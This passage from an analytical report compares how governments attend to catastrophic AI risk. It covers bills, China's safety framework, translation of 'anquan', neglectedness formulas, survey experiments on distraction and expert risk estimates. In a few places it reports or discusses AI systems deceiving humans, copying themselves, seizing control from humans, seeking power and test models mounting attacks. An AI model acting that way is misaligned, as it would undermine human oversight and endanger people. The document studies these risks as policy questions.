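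The Labour backbencher Alex Sobel later introduced the far stricter Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had written. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would ban the development of systems that could neutralize or get around human authorities, allow prison sentences for violations, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Bills from individual members rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time. But Britain has so few AI bills that this one could greatly change the share devoted to catastrophic risk, while in the United States it would be one of thousands.

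### China's framework and standards

China regulates AI through a series of narrower rules. The World Internet Conference lists measures on generative AI services, labels for AI-generated content, human-like chatbots and AI agents. The first three mainly concern content and users. Counting these measures by title would therefore give catastrophic risk a low share.

The document most relevant to catastrophic risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee known as TC260 published in September 2024. It is guidance rather than law. As Chin summarizes it, the framework divides risks into two groups:

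- risks inherent in the technology, from models and algorithms, data, and AI systems
- risks from its use, which are cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks

None of these seven classes is called loss of control, so a count of headings would give the framework 0 of 7, compared with 1 of 4 (25%) for the EU's Code of Practice. But under ethical risks, the framework warns that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A second version, in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. Measuring both the early discussion and the later increase in emphasis requires coding the text under the headings in both versions.

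A TC260 standard for generative AI services includes a similar warning. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote a clause telling companies to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. They also quote its passages on other subjects, including content that "violates core Socialist values" and users who repeatedly ask for illegal information. Under single-label coding, the standard would almost certainly count as content regulation.

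Wasil and Durgin show that influential people in both countries have discussed extreme risks, but they searched specifically for statements acknowledging such risks, so their collection can't show what share of all statements these make up. In July 2026, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization that follows Chinese AI safety closely, published the second version of a framework that offers advice on managing frontier risks but doesn't measure policy attention. No count of Chinese policy documents appears to give a share for catastrophic risk.

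It is also unclear which Chinese organization to compare with the British institute. One candidate is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which does research and has no obvious regulatory role. Its researchers helped write the World Internet Conference's report, which warns that there is no rigorous scientific guarantee that superintelligence would remain controllable. The report states that it doesn't represent any country's position, so the warning is evidence of what Chinese experts are discussing, not of government policy.

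### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so the choice between them in English can be arbitrary. TC260 uses *anquan* in the Chinese titles of both its framework and its standard for generative AI. The framework's official English title uses "safety", but Wasil and Durgin translate the standard's title as "Security Requirements". A search of the English titles for "AI safety" would find only the framework.

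Searching the original Chinese avoids this inconsistency but returns a lot of irrelevant text. The article by 高 on EU enforcement uses *anquan* three times, to describe worldwide concern about AI safety after the OpenAI incident, cybersecurity, and a secure channel for whistleblowers. Only the first use relates to catastrophic risk. The word was also in the name of TC260, the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, so a search could match a document because of who published it.

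Translation can greatly change the measured share for China, because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". In a hypothetical set of 100 Chinese AI documents, 45 use the word for cybersecurity and data protection, 20 for control of online content, and five for severe harm from advanced AI. The other 30 don't use it. If every use were translated as "safety" and counted as attention to catastrophic risk, the measured share would be 70% instead of 5%.

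| How the translator renders *anquan* | Documents matching "safety" | Documents matching "security" |
|---|---|---|
| Always "security" | 0 | 70 |
| Always "safety" | 70 | 0 |
| "Security" for cybersecurity and data, "safety" for the rest | 25 | 45 |

The third translator is the most careful, since English speakers do talk about "content safety", but searching that translation still overstates the share fivefold. Searching for either word gives 70% with all three translators, which is at least consistent and suits a count based on the broad definition.

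The same ambiguity can create or hide a change. Chinese can use the same name for Britain's AI Safety Institute and the AI Security Institute it became, so the renaming, which disrupts an English word count, might not affect a Chinese one.

More specific terms help but can still be ambiguous. Wasil and Durgin began with 通用人工智能, the usual term for artificial general intelligence, and found others such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). But 通用 also means "general-purpose", and 高 uses it for the models that the EU regulates. A Chinese article about copyright rules for those models could therefore match a search for human-level AI. Similarly, 失控 (loss of control) can also describe a car. The safest method is to have someone who reads Chinese classify the original documents with the same codebook used for the English ones.

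### Three indicators for four governments

Document counts aren't comparable across governments, so the table instead shows whether each government has binding rules on severe harm from frontier models, whether it has a public body dedicated to the problem, and what place the problem has in its main AI strategy. "Gap" means that comparable evidence is missing, not that the government pays no attention to the problem.

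| | Binding rules | Dedicated public body | Place in the main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes: the AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes: the AI Office, with 36 people in the relevant unit | Gap: the Act is a law, not a strategy |
| United States | Partial: three state laws and one use of export controls, but no federal law | Yes: CAISI, which has testing agreements with five companies (staff: gap) | Secondary: evaluating frontier models is one of many goals |
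| United Kingdom | None by January 2026 | Yes: the AI Security Institute (budget and staff: gap) | Secondary: the 2025 plan recommends supporting the institute |
| China | Partial: binding rules on generative AI, with loss of control mostly in guidance and standards | Partial: a research institute in Beijing (powers, budget and staff: gap) | Gap: the framework is separate from the national AI strategy |

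The World Internet Conference's 130 detailed indicators include similar questions, such as whether a country has mandatory duties for general-purpose or frontier models, a national AI safety institute and a current AI strategy. It graded each country on 22 broader indicators but gave no overall scores or rankings. Each grade combines several of the detailed indicators, so the grades can't supply the missing budgets and staff numbers. But the method usefully distinguishes adopting a rule from carrying it out. A country can get one of the top two grades for laws and policies only if its authorities have also acted on a particular AI product, at least by opening an investigation or calling a regulatory meeting.

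### Which rankings hold up

The first two indicators have enough evidence for a simple score. Let "yes" be 1, "partial" 0.5 and "none" 0, and let w be the weight on binding rules, with the rest of the weight on the public body:

score = w × binding rules + (1 − w) × public body

| | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| United States | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
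| United Kingdom | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| China | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The EU ranks first at every weight between 0 and 1, followed by the United States. Britain ranks above China if the public body is given more weight than binding rules, and below it if binding rules are given more. If a researcher counted only federal legislation, the United States would score 0 for binding rules, the same as Britain, and the two would tie.

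Even the EU's first place depends on what the indicators measure. A third indicator could record whether the government had kept a frontier model off the market because of its dangers. The United States did so in June 2026, at least for a few weeks, while the EU had not opened a formal investigation by early December. If all three indicators had equal weight, the United States would score 0.83 and the EU 0.67.

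Britain would probably rank near the top on an indicator of public research on controlling advanced AI. The World Internet Conference notes that the first frontier trends report from Britain's AI Security Institute drew on tests of more than 30 systems, and the institute has teams working on control and alignment. Britain could therefore rank first on this indicator while ranking last on binding rules.

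The most reliable result is that the EU's binding rules have the widest scope. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six American state bills and the EU's Code of Practice, and found that all nine call for writing a safety framework, publishing at least part of it, assessing risks and reducing them. The American bills apply these steps mainly to disasters that kill more than 50 or 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also covers infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm, and it can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

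The EU leads partly because its rules cover more kinds of risk, including manipulation and violations of rights, which often fall outside the middle definition of catastrophic risk. If the comparison covers only mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the EU's rules look much more like those of California, New York and Illinois. The EU still leads Britain and the American federal government, because neither has a general law requiring frontier developers to deal with those risks.

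## Share or absolute amount as a measure of neglect

People who say that policymakers neglect catastrophic risk usually point to its low share of AI policy attention. But in the literature on choosing which problems to work on, a problem is neglected if it receives few resources in total, regardless of its share. The share can fall while the total rises, and vice versa.

### The neglectedness framework

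Holden Karnofsky developed a framework for comparing problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness around 2013, according to *ITN framework*. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organization that gives career advice, uses the formula to ask how much good one more worker or dollar would do:

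good done / extra unit = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra unit)

The three fractions on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra unit.

If R units of work already go to a problem, one more unit increases that work by a fraction 1/R, so neglectedness is high when R is small. The formula depends only on the amount of work on that problem, not on the total amount of AI policy work.

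R matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, which leaves less productive ones for those who come later. 80,000 Hours considers it most likely that returns diminish logarithmically:

V = k ln R, so the value of one more unit is k / R

Here V is the good done so far and k reflects the problem's importance and tractability. Under this rule, going from 10 to 20 workers does as much good as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

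Suppose a legislature considers 200 AI bills in one year and 2,000 a few years later:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| All AI bills | 200 | 2,000 |
| Bills on catastrophic risk | 20 | 80 |
| Share | 10% | 4% |
| Increase from one more bill on catastrophic risk | 5% | 1.25% |

The share fell by more than half, but the number of bills quadrupled. Someone who used the share would conclude that legislators neglect the risk more than before. According to the formula, the risk is only a quarter as neglected, and one more bill would do a quarter as much good if k stayed the same.

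But k may change. If AI became ten times as dangerous over the same period, an extra bill in the later year would do 2.5 times as much good as one in the earlier year (10 × 20/80). The number of bills can therefore rise too slowly to keep up with a growing problem.

The absolute amount has the advantage of needing no denominator. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a problem with 100 full-time workers scores 8 for neglectedness and one with 1,000 scores 6. Non-technical work at AI safety organizations, estimated at 500 people, would score about 6.6, even though nobody knows how many people work on AI policy as a whole.

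The formula requires the same definition of the problem throughout. Loss of control alone has fewer people working on it than catastrophic risk as a whole, so it looks more neglected. But solving it would also prevent less harm, because it would not address AI-assisted biological attacks. Someone who counted only the people working on loss of control, but used the importance of catastrophic risk as a whole, would exaggerate the value of further work.

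A problem may also receive little work for a good reason. 80,000 Hours gives the example of aging, which few institutes study directly, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to prevent. And returns to extra work don't always diminish. A bill that needs 51 votes fails with 40, so the last 11 can be worth far more than the first 40. Attention to a new risk might similarly achieve little until a majority of legislators care about it.

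### When the share is the better measure

The best argument for using the share is that policymakers' time is limited. A committee that holds 20 hearings a year can't add one on loss of control without dropping something else or finding another slot. When the total is fixed like this, the share and the amount move together, but the share also shows what the committee passed over.

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner based their theory of government on limited attention. Committees and agencies can work on many subjects at once, but major decisions need the attention of a few leaders, who can deal with only a few subjects at a time. Officials therefore ignore many warnings until a crisis or a campaign forces a subject onto the agenda, and then attention rises sharply, often by more than the new information justifies. Jones and Baumgartner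 found a similar pattern in budgets, where most yearly changes are small and a few are very large.

Their theory makes a low share hard to interpret, because legislators may have considered a risk and judged it small, or may not yet have given it serious thought. A high share measured just after a shock, such as Coxon's resignation in September 2026, may not last.

The share also matters when the amount of material grows faster than the time people have to read it. Suppose a congressional aide reads 50 papers on AI each year, chosen at random. If 20 of 200 papers concern catastrophic risk, the aide reads about five of them. If the total grows to 2,000 and 80 concern catastrophic risk, the aide reads about two, even though there are four times as many papers on the subject. In practice, aides choose what to read, and a well-written briefing from a trusted source can reach them however many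 other papers are published.

The main objection to using the share is that attention to AI as a whole can grow. The share of all policy attention that goes to catastrophic AI risk is the product of two fractions:

share of all attention = AI's share of all attention × catastrophic risk's share of AI attention

If a legislature holds 1,000 hearings a year and AI's share rises from 2% to 10%, the number of AI hearings rises from 20 to 100. Even if catastrophic risk's share of AI hearings falls from 10% to 4%, the number of hearings on it doubles from two to four. The 80 extra AI hearings replace hearings on other subjects, such as farming or transport, so a study limited to AI policy would not measure the loss.

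The whole agenda can also grow. *The Great Broadening* (2019), by Jones, Sean Theriault and Michelle Whyman, describes how the US government took up many new subjects between the late 1950s and the late 1970s. But this expansion took about two decades, and a legislature can do little to lengthen its calendar in a single session.

The right measure therefore depends on what is scarce. The total number of hearings and floor votes is nearly fixed, so a topic's share of them is a good indicator of priorities. The total number of bills and think-tank papers can grow, so the number on a topic should be reported alongside its share.

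### Whether one risk crowds out another

People who complain that warnings about extinction distract from present harms assume that attention to AI is close to fixed. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also warned against letting apocalyptic fears distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out catastrophic risks.

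Shares are a bad way to test for such displacement because they have to add up to 100%. If the number of bills on catastrophic risk rises from 5 to 20 while the number on present harms stays at 95, the share on present harms still falls from 95% to 83%. A researcher should instead look for a fall in the number of bills on present harms, or for slower growth than there would otherwise have been.

Swoboda and colleagues test each supposed effect of existential-risk talk in three steps: whether the effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for instance, rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. They found no evidence that warnings about extinction caused the increase, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Even if the warnings had brought in money, some of it could have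 paid for work on present harms.

The events of 2023 are a rough test of displacement in policy. Talk of extinction increased sharply that spring, after an open letter called for a pause in AI development and many scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction risk. If attention to present harms had collapsed as a result, there should be signs of it later that year:

- President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as safety.
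- Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes between June and November.
- The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its grant in 2021 had been $570,000 over five years.
- Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" became more common than they had been between ChatGPT's release and the spring.

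Britain's AI Safety Summit that November is the best example on the other side. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. A summit has few slots, so any slot used for extinction could not go to discrimination. The organizers explained that other international and national bodies were already dealing with present harms.

These events make a collapse very unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller effect. ChatGPT had increased interest in almost everything related to AI, so work on present harms might have grown even faster without the warnings. The grants show only that total money grew, and present harms could have received more money but a smaller share.

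Experiments can provide the missing comparison. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone.

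Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating compared with the control group. The last column is the p-value, corrected for the large number of tests. A value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

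| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
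| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made participants more worried about existential harm without consistently reducing their worry about immediate harm. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The second study found a fall of 0.42 points, as the critics would predict, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the larger third study. Based on the published figures, the third study's margin of error was about 0.3 points in either direction, so its result is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points but not with one of 0.42.

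Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern rather than policymakers' time. A participant can rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10, but a committee chair with one free afternoon has to choose between them. The first two studies also asked participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, but the main test of distraction used the ratings. Participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from years of lobbying. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out, the result leaves open whether such stories affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

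Public opinion could still influence policymakers indirectly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about extinction have not led to lasting public mobilization. They found that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If legislators follow their voters, this finding is a reason to doubt that extinction warnings will displace those subjects on the policy agenda.

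No comparable experiment has measured legislators' time. A researcher could ask congressional offices to record the hours they work on each AI issue for several months, then see how the hours on present harms changed after a sudden burst of news about catastrophe. Offices that handle little AI policy could serve as a comparison group. The evidence so far is good enough to reject the claim that warnings about extinction eliminated attention to present harms, but not the claim that they reduced the number of hearings on them.

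### What a proportionate share would be

Calling a share too low requires some idea of what it should be. One common answer is that effort should be proportional to expected harm, which is each harm's size multiplied by its probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) attributes this advice to the international risk-management standard ISO 31000.

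The study asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy, which Hung and colleagues also counted in federal documents. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and companies added no further measures against AI risks and one in which they made practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

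| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with practical measures. The other 17 risks were between 5% and 10%.

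These figures give a rough proportionate share. With practical measures, the three risks closest to catastrophic risk add up to 33 points (12 + 12 + 9), and all 24 risks add up to between 159 and 244 points, depending on where the other 17 lie in their range. If attention were proportional to the chance of catastrophe, the three risks would therefore get between 14% and 21% of it.

The result was similar on a separate question, where experts had to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8% of experts, and dangerous capabilities by 21.6%. If everyone made three choices, those two risks received about 16% of all choices. This question is closer to the problem policymakers face, because choosing one risk meant leaving out another.

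In federal documents, the three risks accounted for 10.4% of all mentions, so it is tempting to conclude that they deserve up to twice as much attention. Hung and colleagues warn against this kind of comparison. In their study, they subtract the share of documents that mention a sector from experts' ratings of how vulnerable the sector is, but they caution that the two are "not commensurable quantities". The ratings run from 1 to 5, and they convert each rating v to a number between 0 and 1:

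gap = (v − 1) / 4 − share of documents

A sector with a rating of 5 that appears in 44% of the documents on some risk has a gap of 1 − 0.44, or 0.56. To close the gap, every document on the risk would have to mention that sector, including documents about schools or drones. Hung and colleagues don't think that would be sensible, and they note that most gaps are positive simply because of how the formula works. They use the gaps only to rank sectors.

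The same reasoning applies to ratings of severity. The five most severe risks in the Delphi study had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. A score of 3.49 doesn't imply that a risk should appear in any particular percentage of documents. Probabilities are somewhat better because they have a natural zero and their sums are more meaningful, but the 14% to 21% figure still depends on several debatable assumptions.

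One assumption is that all catastrophes are equally bad. The study would count both a disaster that killed two million people and one that killed everyone as catastrophic, but someone who cares about expected deaths would treat them very differently. A 12% chance of a million deaths is 120,000 expected deaths, while a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people is eight million. Even a small chance of extinction could then justify giving extinction risk most of the attention, which is why Price's rule about disastrous failures can make almost any current share look too low.

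Another assumption is that the experts are right. Many volunteered for the study, and they rated only risks in their own fields, so they may worry more than other experts. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though their threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths instead of one million. The Delphi ratings also predate the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's test models in the summer of 2026, which may have changed some experts' minds.

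Philosophers dispute the probability of loss of control in particular. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Most people would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, because they also care about other people and the law. The argument supports the fear of catastrophe only if it shows that AI systems would want power badly enough to permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad concludes that its leading versions don't show this.

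Accepting this objection would change the narrow share far more than the middle one. Suppose it reduced the chance of a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals from 9% to 1%:

| Proportionate share | At 9% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: AI pursuing its own goals | 4–6% | 0.4–0.7% |
| Middle: all three risks | 14–21% | 11–17% |

The middle share doesn't depend on AI systems seeking power, because a terrorist could use one that doesn't. So some disagreement about the proper share is about which definition to use.

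Proportionality also ignores how much can be done about each risk. If returns are logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours assumes, one more hour on a risk is worth k / R, where R is the number of hours already spent on it and k is a constant for that risk. A government then does the most good when k / R is the same for every risk. Each risk's share of the hours should therefore be proportional to its k, which depends on tractability as well as expected harm.

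If risk A has three times the expected harm of risk B and the two are equally tractable, A should get 75% of the hours. If an extra hour of work is half as effective against A, its k is 1.5 times B's, and it should get 60%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts about tractability. The chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about ten percentage points in the scenario with practical measures, which may mean that this risk is easier to reduce, or just that it started higher.

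The 14% to 21% range is therefore one possible standard, based on one group of experts and one definition of catastrophe. It is still useful for checking extreme claims. Someone who thinks 2% is too high a share for all three risks must reject most of these experts' probabilities or believe that policy can do little about the risks.

### Partial credit for measures with other aims

Some policies, such as audit requirements, can reduce catastrophic risk even if legislators adopted them for other reasons. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort, as opposed to the direct effort of people consciously working on a problem. It suggests, for example, that most progress on preventing aging probably comes from ordinary medical research.

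Work on present harms can have similar benefits. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI systems could make other existential risks worse through their effects on society and politics. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay skeptical of fears about superintelligence, argues that work on present concerns could reduce longer-term risks. Its example is AI in automated nuclear-strike systems, where a flawed and fairly unintelligent program could cause a disaster. A rule requiring military software to be reliable might prevent such a disaster without mentioning extinction.

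A researcher can include such measures by giving them a score between 0 and 1. If D documents directly address catastrophic risk, I others help indirectly, and each indirect document gets a credit of q, the share in a corpus of N documents is:

S = (D + qI) / N

In the federal corpus of 684 documents, ten give good coverage to AI pursuing its own goals, and 73 give good coverage to the security of AI systems. The overlap between the two groups is unknown, so the number of indirect documents, those that cover security well but not AI pursuing its own goals, could be anywhere from 63, if all ten are among the 73, to 73, if none are.

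| Credit for each security document | Share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.4–2.5% |
| 0.25 | 3.8–4.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.1–6.8% |
| 1 | 10.7–12.1% |

Counting security documents at half weight multiplies the share by more than four. Including brief mentions makes the effect larger, and the share rises from 5.6% to between 27% and 30%. This is because 332 documents mention system security, so the estimate then mostly measures attention to security.

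Half weight is also too high for many of these documents. It implies that two security documents do as much to prevent loss of control as one written for that purpose. That may be true of a rule on protecting model weights, but not of one on securing office software. If only 15 of the 73 documents protected advanced models or tested them for dangerous behavior, and the rest got no credit, the share would be at most 2.6%. Scoring each document by what it requires takes more work than giving them all the same score, but it is feasible with only 73 to read.

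How much credit a rule deserves also depends on the risk. A security rule might deserve half credit for addressing misuse and almost none for addressing the concentration of power, which Saeri and colleagues consider more a matter of markets and politics.

Partial credit could also be negative. A policy that helped developers release models faster, with less time for testing, might increase catastrophic risk even if it also funded cybersecurity. Subtracting such policies would be consistent, but the share would then measure protection instead of attention. It is better to score harmful policies as zero and list them separately.

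Indirect work must not be counted twice in the neglectedness formula. Suppose there are 20 bills directly about catastrophic risk and 60 indirect ones, each counted as half a direct bill. The effective total is 50 bills, so one more direct bill adds 2%. 80,000 Hours prefers to count only direct work when assessing neglectedness, and to account for indirect work by lowering the estimate of tractability. One more direct bill then adds 5% to the direct bills, which make up 40% of the effective total, so the total still rises by 2% (0.05 × 0.4). Both methods give the same answer, but adding indirect work to the total and also lowering tractability would make further work on catastrophic risk look less valuable than it is.
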